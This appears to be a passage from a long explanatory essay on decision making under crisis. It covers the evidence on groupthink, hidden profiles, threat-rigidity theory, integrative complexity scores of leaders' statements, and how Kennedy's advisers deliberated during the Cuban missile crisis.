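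Aldag and Fuller object that this result is true almost by definition, because a group whose leader blocks discussion of alternatives will consider few of them. That is a fair criticism of studies that count only alternatives, but it applies less to Flowers's experiment, where each member had some facts that the others lacked. A pushy leader could have heard those facts before overruling everyone, but often did not.

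Only one laboratory study has tested insulation. The more insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions but, contrary to Janis's predictions, also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often.

There is little evidence that the eight symptoms of groupthink occur together. Esser describes a commercial questionnaire with five items for each symptom. People's answers to items that measure the same symptom should agree, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, so the questionnaire could not reliably measure any of the symptoms. A poor questionnaire might hide a real syndrome, but broader tests have also found little support for the theory. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in a 2000 experiment. Two were supported, and seven significant results were the opposite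 of what the theory predicted.

Janis insisted that a case counted as groupthink only if practically all of the symptoms were present, along with their causes and effects. The theory in that strict form has very little support. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that groups tend to hear fewer facts and consider fewer options when the leader has already indicated which one to choose.

### Do worse processes lead to worse outcomes?

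The last step in Janis's argument is that a careless decision process leads to a bad result. Herek and colleagues had found that presidential decisions with more of the seven failings tended to end worse. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, criticized both their evidence and their criteria. He checked the study against new evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the study's best documented case, and concluded that its sources were incomplete. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

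Changing the score for Cuba, one of 19 crises, would probably not remove the overall pattern. But if the published sources were misleading about the crisis historians knew best, they could easily be misleading about the other 18.

The scorers probably also knew how each crisis had ended. Aldag and Fuller cite experimental evidence that people who learn of a bad result infer a bad process. Suppose all 19 groups had three failings, and scorers found all three when a crisis ended badly but only two when it ended well. The study would show a link between process and outcome even though process made no difference. To rule this out, the scorers would need records with the endings removed, which is hardly possible for events this famous.

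### What a deadline adds

Historical crises combine time pressure with danger, politics and personality, so experiments are a better guide to the effect of a deadline. In a suggestive 1978 study, Courtright told some student groups that time was short and that they had to cooperate, and others that arguing was the best way to solve a problem. Among the groups told that time was short, the cohesive ones disagreed less than the others. But because these groups were also told to cooperate, that instruction may explain the result, and Courtright found no significant effect on the quality of decisions.

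Psychologists call the wish for a definite answer instead of continued uncertainty the *need for closure*. In a study of this need, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster (1991) had one member of a real group disagree with the others at different points before a decision was due. The others rejected the dissenter more strongly when the disagreement came close to the deadline. A minister with doubts may therefore do better to raise them on Monday than an hour before Friday's vote.

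A deadline also gives more weight to group members' initial opinions. Janice Kelly and Steven Karau (1999) found that the effect of time pressure on a group's decision depended on its members' initial preferences. If most members already favour the better option, cutting the discussion short may do little harm. It is dangerous when each member has been given incomplete and misleading information.

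### A hidden profile

In what researchers call a hidden profile, group members can identify the best option only when they pool facts that each of them alone knows. Suppose a hospital has lost power, and three officials must send its patients to either West or East hospital. Each fact they know describes an advantage of one of these two hospitals, and all the facts are equally important.

| Who knows the facts | Advantages of West | Advantages of East |
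|---|---|---|
| All three officials | 4 | 1 |
| Only the first official | 0 | 2 |
| Only the second official | 0 | 2 |
| Only the third official | 0 | 2 |
| **What each official sees** | **4** | **3** |
| **All the facts together** | **4** | **7** |

East has seven advantages and West has four, but each official arrives knowing all four of West's and only three of East's, and so thinks West is better. If they vote at once, West wins unanimously. If they begin by giving reasons for their choice, they will go through West's four advantages, which they all already know, and will probably leave more confident without having learned anything.

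More time helps because it makes unshared facts more likely to come up. Suppose that in a short meeting each official has a 10% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact that all three know has a 27% chance of coming up (1 − 0.9³), while a fact that only one knows has a 10% chance. To favor East, an official needs to hear at least two of the four facts about it that the other two officials hold. The chance of hearing at least two is about 5% in the short meeting, but 69% in a longer one where each official has a 50% chance of mentioning each fact.

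The basic pattern is well established, although real discussions are less random than this and people do not simply count facts. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups talked far more about information everyone shared than about what only individual members knew. Groups with a hidden profile were also eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the facts. These laboratory tasks are built to mislead, so the figure does not measure how often hidden profiles occur in government. They seem likely wherever ministries, agencies and companies each hold their own information, as they do in most crises.

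### What a leader can do

Janis advised leaders not to state a preference at the start, and the experiments on directive leaders support this advice. His model was George Marshall, the secretary of state behind the Marshall Plan. According to the *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies*, Marshall revealed so little of his view that George Kennan, who led the group drafting proposals for him, learned from a newspaper that Marshall had accepted them. Janis also suggested assigning a member to argue against the plan and, once the group has tentatively agreed, holding a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts. Given Kruglanski and Webster's result, that meeting should not be left until just before the deadline. According to the same summary, Janis had no research showing that his remedies worked.

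A leader who withholds an opinion may help a cabinet less than a laboratory group. Aldag and Fuller note that the experiments on groupthink used students and never generals, managers or politicians. Ministers often know what their leader wants to hear before a meeting starts, unlike students who have just met theirs.

The leader should also ask members to write down privately what they know before anyone speaks. In the hospital example, the three lists would reveal all seven advantages of East within a few minutes. The lists should contain facts about every option, including facts against the writer's favourite, and voting should probably come later. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. If the three officials began by reading out their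 choices, they would hear "West" three times and might see no reason to keep discussing.

Making members answer for the decision might also help, and it takes almost no time. Marceline Kroon and her colleagues asked students to act as prison administrators dealing with a riot. Those who expected to account for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly, and made better, less risky decisions. However, only one person judged the quality of the decisions, and in a second study the benefits appeared mainly in groups of men.

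Private views do little good if the leader doesn't share them with the group. Kennedy and Rusk both received Schlesinger's written objections to the Bay of Pigs invasion. But when Kennedy asked his advisers one by one for a vote at a meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger. Rusk never told the group that three officials outside it had also raised strong objections. Someone needs to read written objections aloud or show them to every member while there is still time to change the plan.

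## Does threat narrow leaders' thinking and pull authority to the top?

Janis was writing about small, close-knit groups. The broader theory of threat rigidity holds that danger makes individuals, groups and whole organizations fall back on what they already know how to do (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, 1981). Amabile and Conti (1999), who apply the theory to companies cutting staff, define a threat as an event or circumstance from which people expect harm to their vital interests. If the theory is right, a leader in a crisis takes over more decisions just as she becomes less able to make them well.

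### From threat to habit

According to the theory, people under threat attend to fewer things and use fewer sources of information. Influence also passes to fewer people, higher up the hierarchy. Both changes make an organization more likely to do whatever it has practised most.

Suppose a bank is short of cash, a problem it has always solved by selling bonds. The treasurer watches the cash balance and stops reading reports from the branches, the chief executive takes over decisions that branch managers used to make, and the bank sells bonds. If this is the usual seasonal shortage, selling quickly is the right response. But if customers are withdrawing their money because they have heard that the bonds have lost value, the sale confirms the rumour and speeds up the run. The branch managers knew what customers were saying, but the executives were no longer listening to them.

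Rigidity is therefore more likely to help when the threat is familiar. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review written for emergency managers, accepts that learned responses can work but concludes that they often do harm when a threat is large, unforeseen and new. Suppose a habit succeeds against 90% of familiar threats and 20% of new ones, while a fresh analysis, which takes longer, succeeds against 70% of both. The habit succeeds more often overall if more than about 71% of threats are familiar. That may well be true for a fire brigade, but it probably isn't for a finance ministry in a once-in-a-generation panic. People who have narrowed their attention may also miss the signs that a threat is new.

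Staw and his co-authors built their case from earlier work rather than new data, including experiments on individuals under stress and studies of cohesion and conformity in groups. But similar patterns in people and organizations may have different causes. A frightened person may consider less information because fear narrows attention, while a company under threat may do so because it has cancelled meetings and cut its research budget.

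Later evidence gives the theory some support. Keinan's threatened students stopped searching before they had seen every alternative, which fits its account of individuals. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, used a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events assign firms to groups roughly as an experimenter would. They found that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research and development less dynamic, although firms stay adaptive under some conditions. Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Managerial autism*, studied five fast-growing Australian firms founded just before the 2008 downturn. They suggest that the effect can reinforce itself, because rigid ways of managing staff probably created more stress, but five firms are too few to show how common this is.

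Testing of the theory has not kept up with its popularity. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025) and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop it. They call for research on which kinds of threat cause rigidity, what strengthens or prevents it, and how its effects unfold over time and across levels. These gaps matter for crises because the theory's definition of threat covers both a company shedding staff over a year and a cabinet with two days to respond to an ultimatum, and there is no strong reason to expect the same response from both.

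### Which decisions belong at the top?

Hermann expected the highest levels of government to make crisis decisions. They might do so because leaders know that the public will hold them responsible, and because officials who fear blame have a reason to pass difficult choices upwards. Japan's prime minister intervened personally in the response at Fukushima in 2011.

But authority can also move down or sideways. In Berlin in 1948, General Clay called for the airlift as a stopgap, a month before Truman and his advisers agreed to keep it going. Authority may shift this way because leaders are out of reach, have too many other decisions to make, or lack the technical knowledge. The law may also give the decision to another body, such as a central bank, and some leaders would rather let someone else take the blame. A single crisis can concentrate some decisions and disperse others, so it may be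 too crude to ask whether an organization "became more centralized".

Whether centralizing authority helps depends on the decision. It can help when several people need the same scarce resource. Suppose three hospitals lose power and the region has one mobile generator. One hospital has forty minutes of battery left and the others have several hours. If any of the three can order the generator, it goes to whichever calls first, and if the calls come in random order, the hospital in most danger has only a one-in-three chance of getting it. A single dispatcher who phones all three can send it to the right hospital within minutes.

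Another reason to centralize is that agencies can give conflicting orders, and someone with authority over both has to choose between them. If the police send evacuees south while the army closes the southern road for its convoys, each plan may be sensible by itself, but together they will strand thousands of people.

Centralizing fails when people at the site know things that headquarters does not. For example, ten repair teams might each have one decision to make after an earthquake, with every mistake costing $1 million. A team at the site would choose correctly 80% of the time, while headquarters, relying on hour-old reports, would do so 60% of the time. On average, mistakes would cost $2 million in total if the teams decided and $4 million if headquarters did.

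Now suppose that the teams also share a reserve of fuel. If they all help themselves, there is a 50% chance that it runs out, which would cost another $6 million, or $3 million on average. The expected cost is now $5 million if the teams control everything and $4 million if headquarters does. If headquarters allocates the fuel and leaves the repairs to the teams, it falls to $2 million.

This comparison favors headquarters because it assumes that every team gets an immediate answer. If headquarters needs fifteen minutes for each decision, the tenth team waits two and a half hours.

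A leader should therefore take over the few decisions that draw on the same resource or could contradict one another, and leave the rest to the people who know most about them. Some emergency services have command structures that can expand and contract for similar reasons. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that leaders will instead take over decisions because they feel threatened, whether or not those decisions need to be made together.

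### Scoring what leaders say

Because presidents do not take psychological tests during a crisis, researchers study their words to learn whether threat narrows their thinking. The usual measure is *integrative complexity*. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes its two components. Differentiation means recognizing more than one legitimate view or aspect of an issue. Integration means seeing how these are connected, for example through a trade-off. Scorers rate each passage from 1 to 7, as in these invented statements by an official whose town lies below a cracked dam.

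| Score | What the scorer looks for | Invented statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One view, with no qualification | "The dam is cracked, so everyone must leave tonight. Anyone who disagrees is gambling with lives." |
| 3 | At least two legitimate views, not connected | "Leaving tonight would protect people if the dam breaks. On the other hand, moving hospital patients in the dark is dangerous too." |
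| 5 | Views that the speaker connects or combines | "The longer we wait, the greater the risk of a flood, but the safer the roads become. So we should clear the lowest streets tonight, where the flood risk is worse, and move the hospital at dawn." |
| 7 | A general principle that explains how several connected parts affect one another | "A warning works only if people trust it, and each warning changes that trust. If we clear the town on weak evidence, fewer people will leave next time. Engineers will then wait until they are surer, which leaves every town less time. Tonight's order has to protect both the people here and the next warning, so we should clear the lowest streets and publish the readings that would make us go further." |

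Scores of 2, 4 and 6 go to passages that imply the next level without spelling it out. The scale measures the structure of an argument, not its correctness, so the official who scored 1 is giving the best advice if the dam is about to burst.

Scoring unavoidably involves some judgment. Training material from the University of British Columbia includes a paragraph about admirers of the poet Tennyson whose official score is 2. Some expert scorers insist it deserves a higher score for differentiation, and a few of them even see a hint of integration.

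Researchers normally average the scores of at least five randomly chosen paragraphs for each person and period. If four of a leader's paragraphs score 1 and one scores 5, his average is 1.8, which suggests simple thinking even though he explained a trade-off clearly in one of them. If one of the other four had scored 3, his average would be 2.2. Small changes in an average therefore mean little unless they are based on many more than five paragraphs.

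### The texts of 1914 and 1962

In the best-known comparison, *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored the integrative complexity of diplomatic communications from five crises. The crises of 1914 and of 1950 in Korea led to war, while the Agadir crisis of 1911 (a clash between France and Germany over Morocco), the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in both of those crises, rose in the Cuban missile crisis, and held steady or rose in the other two.

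The contrast is striking, but it rests on only five crises. If complexity had fallen in two of the five for reasons unconnected with war, there would be a one-in-ten chance that these were the two that ended in war. Scoring hundreds of messages doesn't solve this, because messages from the same crisis share the same background.

The content of the messages changed as well as their complexity. *War Motives*, a set of slides on government communications, measures how much more often the messages refer to power than to friendly relations. For Britain and Germany combined, the difference rose from −8.33 early in the July 1914 crisis to 3.33 late in it. For the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962, it fell from 10.67 to −10.50. Governments moving towards war may therefore simplify their arguments and refer more to power at the same time, and we cannot tell from the texts which of these changes,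 if either, helped to cause the war.

Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, suggest that a fall in the complexity of an opposing government's communications may be one sign of a coming attack. Before surprise attacks, complexity fell among the attackers but not among their victims. We would expect this pattern if leaders communicate more simply once they have made up their minds. In that case, the simpler language would be a result of the decision to attack and little evidence of how well they made it.

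False alarms are a problem for any such warning. In *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977) found that the complexity of United Nations speeches on the Middle East had dropped before earlier wars. Complexity was low again in Israeli and Arab speeches in 1976, which they said might reflect the civil war in Lebanon or predict a major outbreak of hostilities in the near future. Israel invaded southern Lebanon in March 1978, but there was no repeat of the wars of 1967 and 1973. Egypt's president flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

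A more recent case has the opposite problem. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, reports scores for 1,255 paragraphs by Mikheil Saakashvili, the president of Georgia, from April to September 2008. His complexity fell after Russia shot down a Georgian drone in April, rose during negotiations from 19 May to 6 August, and fell sharply in the final period, which began on 7 August and included the war with Russia. Suedfeld presents this as the usual pattern. But the last average covers the few days of fighting and the weeks after them, so it could not have predicted the war. An analyst who had only the averages up to 6 August would have seen complexity rising, which is supposed to be a sign of peaceful compromise. (A late drop could be hidden inside the average for the negotiations.)

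### A test with 142 crises

Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, addressed the problem of small samples by having a computer score 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Soviet or Russian leaders. He matched the paragraphs with international crises between 1918 and 2019 and had enough text for 142 crises. Average scores ranged from 1.29 to 2.58, with a median of 1.93.

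Low complexity tended to come before crises. If the coefficient of −1.07 comes from an ordinary logistic regression, a score 0.2 points lower went with about 24% higher odds of a crisis two months later. This difference is modest and could arise because relations were already getting worse and leaders were speaking more harshly.

Once a crisis had begun, the evidence that threat simplifies thinking was mixed. Compared with the leader's own lifetime average, the complexity of their language was 0.07 points lower when violence had triggered the crisis, but 0.11 points higher when the crisis threatened the country's existence or risked grave damage. Both differences are small relative to the range of scores. Still, the gravest crises did not produce the simplest language, as they should have if greater threat always narrowed leaders' thinking.

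Leaders with lower scores also responded more forcefully, on a scale from inaction to violence. This link was no longer statistically significant once Morrison controlled for the gravity of the threat and whether the crisis had started violently. A leader whose country has just been attacked may both speak simply and order a military response, without the first causing the second.

In his 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison tested two competing hypotheses using two datasets on crises and confrontations. Complex thinkers might avoid violence because they are better at finding solutions that both sides can accept, or simple thinkers might avoid it because they look more determined and adversaries leave them alone. Lower complexity went with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which favours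 the first hypothesis. But he found no significant link between complexity and who started the violence, or between complexity and the country's eventual success, which is the most important result for a study of decision quality.

### Tired, economical or strategic?

If leaders' language does become simpler as war approaches, one explanation is that prolonged stress wears people out, which researchers call disruptive stress. The complexity scores for the language of Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general in the American Civil War, fit this explanation well. They fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania, as his army ran short of men and supplies. After he decided to surrender, they rose above their previous level and stayed there for the rest of his life.

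Another explanation is that leaders ration their effort. Complex thinking takes time and energy, so a sensible leader saves it for problems that are important and difficult. In Suedfeld's "cognitive manager" model, the complexity of a leader's thinking rises when a serious problem appears, then drops if the problem outlasts the leader's resources. This model explains the higher scores Morrison found in the gravest crises more easily than threat rigidity does. But it can explain both a rise and a fall after the event, so a fair test would require predicting beforehand when complexity will start to fall.

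A leader may also choose simple language to influence an audience. "Remove the missiles or we will" sounds firmer than a paragraph about both sides' legitimate interests. This objection applies especially to the 1977 comparison because diplomatic messages are meant to influence an adversary's actions.

Comparing leaders' public and private statements should help, since a leader who is only posing in public has less reason to simplify in private. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock list five studies that made this comparison. Two found that private statements were more complex, as posing would produce, and three did not. One of the two, Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that American leaders' private remarks were significantly more complex than their public ones. Judging Kennedy's team by its speeches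 would therefore have underestimated how carefully it was thinking.

The private records from 1962 also show that the team's thinking stayed moderately complex even at the most dangerous moments. Its complexity rose as the advisers grasped the importance of the problem and weighed solutions, then fell as options ran out and no settlement appeared. It did not fall for President Kennedy and his brother Robert, who knew of a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey at a later date. They were presumably as tired as everyone else, so knowing of a way out may have made the difference.

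However, strategy cannot explain all of the evidence. Novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association also wrote more simply in periods of acute social stress, although they had no adversary to impress. Students did the same as a stressful exam approached.

Lack of time could also explain the simpler language. People score lower when they write quickly and with little forethought, and lower in speech than in writing. A president in a crisis has less time to draft and answers more questions on the spot, so his language could become simpler even if he were calm and thinking as well as ever. To separate this from the effect of threat, researchers would need to compare texts that took equally long to prepare.

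All four explanations are plausible, and several may apply to the same leader at once. Evidence from people outside politics makes it likely that stress contributes to the fall in a leader's public scores, but that fall alone does not show that he has stopped thinking clearly.

### Ghostwriters, scorers and software

Presidents seldom write all their own speeches, so a low score could reflect a speechwriter's thinking. Suedfeld and colleagues reply that leaders edit important statements heavily, give their writers firm guidelines, or pick writers who think as they do. Studies that scored both letters and public statements by the same leaders in the same period found no significant difference between the two. This reply and evidence answer part of the objection, but they are less convincing for a crisis, when a statement may go through several departments in a night. Some speeches are also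 entirely other people's work, such as the one the government writes for the British monarch to read out.

Scorers who know how a crisis ended might also see simple thinking wherever a war followed. Researchers here guard against this bias better than in the studies that rated the quality of presidential decisions from historical accounts. They remove names, dates and other clues as far as they can, shuffle the paragraphs, and give them to people who did not prepare the material. A second scorer usually rescores 10% to 20% of the paragraphs. A paragraph about missiles in Cuba is still easy to recognize, but tests with informed and uninformed scorers have found no major differences so far.

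A separate concern is how independent the studies are. Suedfeld wrote in his 2010 review, *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians*, that he or his students did most of the early studies. Other psychologists have since joined in, but the famous comparisons date from that early period.

Computer scoring removes the scorer's hindsight and can cover millions of paragraphs, but it may not measure the same thing as human scoring. In his 2010 report, Suedfeld compared human scores with those of Profiler Plus, a program that counts words such as "possibly" and "certainly". Across 223 passages the correlation was 0.13, so one set of scores accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. For passages that humans had scored 4 or higher, it was 0.01. Profiler Plus measures only differentiation, not how a speaker connects ideas.

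Morrison used a later program, AutoIC, which its developers built to approximate human scores of integrative complexity. *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* reports that it could tell fourteen classic works of philosophy from a large sample of more ordinary writing. This is encouraging, but it is a much easier test than detecting that a prime minister has become slightly less open to compromise over a few days. Random errors in the scores would tend to hide real links between complexity and violence. Systematic errors are worse, because they could create false links. For example, if crisis statements use standard diplomatic phrases that the program scores as simple, leaders' thinking will appear simple in every crisis.

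### When a simple view is better

Suedfeld and colleagues insist that high complexity does not necessarily go with making the right choice. They mention a study of a computer decision-support system that found no link between complex decisions and good ones. Janis's categories seem to encourage equating complexity with good judgment, because Tetlock found in a 1979 study that American leaders made more complex public statements in crises that Janis had classed as free of groupthink than in his groupthink cases.

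*Integrative Complexity and British Decisions during the Munich and Polish Crises* (1994) followed British decision makers through ten episodes in 1938 and 1939. It found that the integrative complexity of Neville Chamberlain's thinking rose and fell as he moved between cooperation and competition with Germany. At Munich his thinking was comparatively complex and Hitler's was not, but Hitler outmanoeuvred him. Chamberlain was trying to balance deterrence with reassurance about Germany's legitimate security concerns. Churchill's much simpler view, that the Nazis understood only force, was closer to the truth.

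The highest score in Morrison's data was for British leaders in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland and Britain did nothing to remove them. The lowest was for the United States in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, when the Johnson administration retaliated against North Vietnam for two reported attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened. More doubt would have helped Johnson, but it is less clear that it would have helped the British.

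Complex reasoning also has drawbacks even when the other side is reasonable. It takes time that other problems need, and it can draw attention to trivial information. In experiments on accountability, students who expected to discuss their views with someone whose opinion they did not know reasoned in more complex ways. But having to answer for decisions also led people to put them off, pass them to others and pay more attention to irrelevant facts. A leader who asks officials to justify their advice should therefore give them a deadline and make clear who has to decide.

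A complex view is most useful while the options are still open. The official below the dam needs to consider the hospital, the roads and the value of future warnings before she decides. Once she decides people must leave, she should tell them so in one sentence.

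## What does the Cuban missile crisis show about deliberating under a deadline?

Kennedy's advisers kept thinking in moderately complex ways during the missile crisis, possibly because they had time to. A U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Kennedy learned of them on the 16th and told the public on the 22nd. In between, he argued in secret about what to do with a group of advisers that became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council.

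The best-known account is *Thirteen Days* (1969) by Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. He gave much of the credit for the peaceful ending to time and open argument. But historians can now compare his memoir with Soviet documents and with President Kennedy's secret recordings of many of the meetings.

### From an air strike to a blockade

This chronology comes mainly from Robert Kennedy's memoir and the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), which cover the 20 October meeting.

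| October 1962 | Events | Options under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 16 | Intelligence officials present the photographs. | Most advisers want an air strike, and a few would do nothing. Later in the day they begin to discuss a blockade. |
| Wednesday 17 | New photographs show at least 16 missiles, perhaps 32, that could be ready within a week. | Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argues for a blockade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want an attack. |
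| Thursday 18 | Kennedy meets the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and does not mention the missiles. | By evening most advisers favour a blockade, but some change their minds when Kennedy questions them. |
| Friday 19 | Kennedy is away campaigning for the congressional elections. | The advisers split into groups and write rival plans. |
| Saturday 20 | Kennedy returns and hears both sides. | He chooses a blockade and keeps an air strike in preparation. |
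| Sunday 21 | An air force general says that even a major surprise attack might miss some missiles. | This removes Kennedy's last doubts about the blockade. |
| Monday 22 | Kennedy tells congressional leaders and then the public. | Many of the congressional leaders want an attack or an invasion. |
| Tuesday 23 | The Organization of American States backs the blockade. | The advisers discuss how to stop ships, and what to do if the Soviets shoot down a U-2. |
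| Wednesday 24 and Thursday 25 | The blockade takes effect. | Kennedy is reluctant to stop and search a Soviet ship. |
| Friday 26 | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sends a conciliatory letter. A Soviet official suggests removing the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. | The advisers consider how to answer. |
| Saturday 27 | Khrushchev now also asks for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. A Soviet missile destroys a U-2 over Cuba and kills its pilot. | The Joint Chiefs want an air strike on Monday and then an invasion. Others suggest bombing the anti-aircraft sites or accepting the first offer. |
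| Sunday 28 | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles. | |

The air strike lost support as the advisers learned what it would involve. The first morning ended with the Pentagon studying a quick strike, possibly followed by an invasion, and the State Department assigned to study how to act without surprising allies and losing their support (Naftali and Zelikow, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*). That afternoon the military commanders agreed that they should attack all significant military targets in Cuba, not only the missiles (JFK Library, 1996). By Saturday the plan had grown to 800 sorties. McNamara expected it to kill several thousand Russians, lead to an invasion and destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. Sixteen missiles were already operational, so if a third of those had survived, the Soviets would still have had about five to fire.

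Waiting was also risky. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that the Soviets would soon camouflage the missiles and that this was the last chance to destroy them. Kennedy agreed that the threat grew every day, and intelligence officials expected about fifty missiles to be operational by mid-December. A blockade would not remove any of them. But the main advantage of a strike over a blockade became much weaker once it was clear that a strike might not remove them all either.

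### What secrecy bought

Kennedy had about six and a half days between seeing the evidence and announcing his decision. To maintain secrecy, he kept to his public schedule, and on Thursday night ten people squeezed into one car to avoid attracting attention with a line of limousines. He also persuaded several newspapers to hold back what they knew. He therefore had some control over the deadline, though by Saturday his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, was warning him that press pressure was becoming intense.

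Robert Kennedy believed that if the group had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, its choice would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks." He wrote this years later, knowing that the blockade had ended peacefully, and he had his own and his brother's reputations to consider. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) points out that he also had help from Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter. His memory was not always reliable. He puts Gromyko's visit on a Wednesday in one chapter and on a Thursday in another.

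The first half of his claim, that a faster decision would have been different, does not depend on his memory. The records of the first day show officials preparing mainly for an air strike. The congressional leaders are a useful comparison because they had to react within minutes of hearing the news. Many wanted an attack or an invasion, and even Senator Fulbright, who had opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion, called for military action. The president remarked afterwards that his own advisers had reacted in much the same way on the first Tuesday. The comparison is rough, since a senator who will not have to give the order may find it easier to demand force, but an air strike still seems the most likely result of a decision made on 16 October.

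Secrecy also closed off some options. Kennedy could have confronted Gromyko privately on Thursday, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later asked why he had not. Kennedy feared that revealing what he knew would give the Soviets the initiative. The allies had little chance to influence the decision. Kennedy had already chosen the blockade when a message from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, arrived on Monday. Kennedy said that it contained the best argument for taking no action, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). He then asked for strong arguments for why the United States had to act. The week of debate greatly improved the comparison between a blockade and an air strike, but it did much less to test whether either was necessary.

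### How the advisers argued

On Friday the advisers divided into a blockade group and an air-strike group. Each drafted a speech for the president and a plan for what would follow, including responses to anything that might go wrong. In the early afternoon the groups exchanged papers, criticized each other's work and returned it for revision. The blockade group had to explain its legal basis and when the navy could use force. The air-strike group had to list its targets, explain how to defend the attack at the United Nations and draft a message to dissuade Khrushchev from retaliating. The Office of the Historian's *October 1962* lists planning papers titled "Limited one-time Strike" and "Blockade", so the memoir is not the only evidence of rival written plans.

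President Kennedy stayed away from many of the discussions. His brother Robert approved, because he had seen people change their advice to suit a president. Robert and a cabinet officer once agreed on a recommendation, but a few minutes later the officer noticed that the president preferred the opposite view and argued fervently for it. The experiments on directive leaders also suggest that a leader can influence the advice a group gives.

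Kennedy also wanted people who would disagree with him, whatever their rank. He relied on Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, to predict how the Soviets would react. He brought back Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, who argued strongly for an air attack.

The blockade Kennedy chose on Saturday left other options open, whereas bombing the missile sites would have been impossible to undo. He expected to learn within a day or two of starting the blockade whether work on the missiles had stopped, and he ordered preparations for a strike in case it had not. He left oil out of the blockade at first because he could add it later.

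In 1961 almost none of Kennedy's advisers openly opposed the Bay of Pigs plan, whereas in 1962 each plan had one group to defend it and another to attack it. Some of the apparent benefit of this procedure may have come from Kennedy himself, who had already learned to distrust confident plans. He had started to question military advice before the missile crisis. In 1961 the military unanimously recommended sending troops to Laos through two small airports. Someone asked what would happen if the enemy disabled the airports when only some of the troops had landed, and was told that the United States would have to destroy Hanoi and might use nuclear weapons. Kennedy did not send the troops.

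### What the recordings change

The tapes have undermined Robert Kennedy's account of his own role. He wrote that he had supported the blockade and opposed a surprise attack on moral grounds. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, Stern finds that Robert Kennedy was a consistent hardliner who opposed a blockade and wanted air strikes. Saturday's minutes only partly support either account. In them, Robert Kennedy called this the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles, but he also proposed starting with a blockade and bombing the sites only if the Soviets kept building. He said that order would make the attack less like Pearl Harbor.

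Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library for 23 years, wrote for History News Network that nobody should still take *Thirteen Days* seriously as a reliable account of the meetings. His warning is fair where the book describes its author's own role, but other records confirm its account of the rival plans and the shift towards a blockade.

President Kennedy's tapes don't cover the discussions that have drawn the most praise, because his microphones were in the White House and the advisers wrote and exchanged their plans at the State Department. Robert Kennedy says that everyone there spoke as an equal, but the tapes can't be used to check this.

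The sociologist David Gibson used the recordings to study how the advisers talked. According to a review by Steyer and Laroche (2013), *Talk at the Brink* (2012) draws on more than twenty hours of tape, while an earlier researcher, Anderson, worked from participants' notes on four meetings. Gibson found that the group repeatedly told the same stories about possible futures, and sometimes settled on a course only after leaving out or suppressing its most frightening consequences.

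Saturday's minutes contain a possible example. If the blockade failed, the fallback was to bomb sites where more missiles would by then be ready to fire. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked whether the United States dared to attack operational missiles. Taylor replied that leaving them there was riskier, and the discussion soon moved on to whether a blockade could keep nuclear warheads out of Cuba. Several people later proposed a blockade followed by a strike, but the minutes record no full answer to Rusk's question. (They are a summary, so the note-taker may have left something out.)

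According to Stern, Kennedy repeatedly resisted both his civilian advisers and the Joint Chiefs. On 27 October, after the loss of the U-2, almost everyone at first agreed to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. The advisers had accepted such a response four days earlier, provided that Kennedy approved it when the time came. He refused to attack yet and asked for proof that the Soviets had shot the plane down. The approval requirement let him stop a plan that had seemed sensible when they accepted it, but it would not have helped if he had agreed with the majority.

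### Who settled the crisis?

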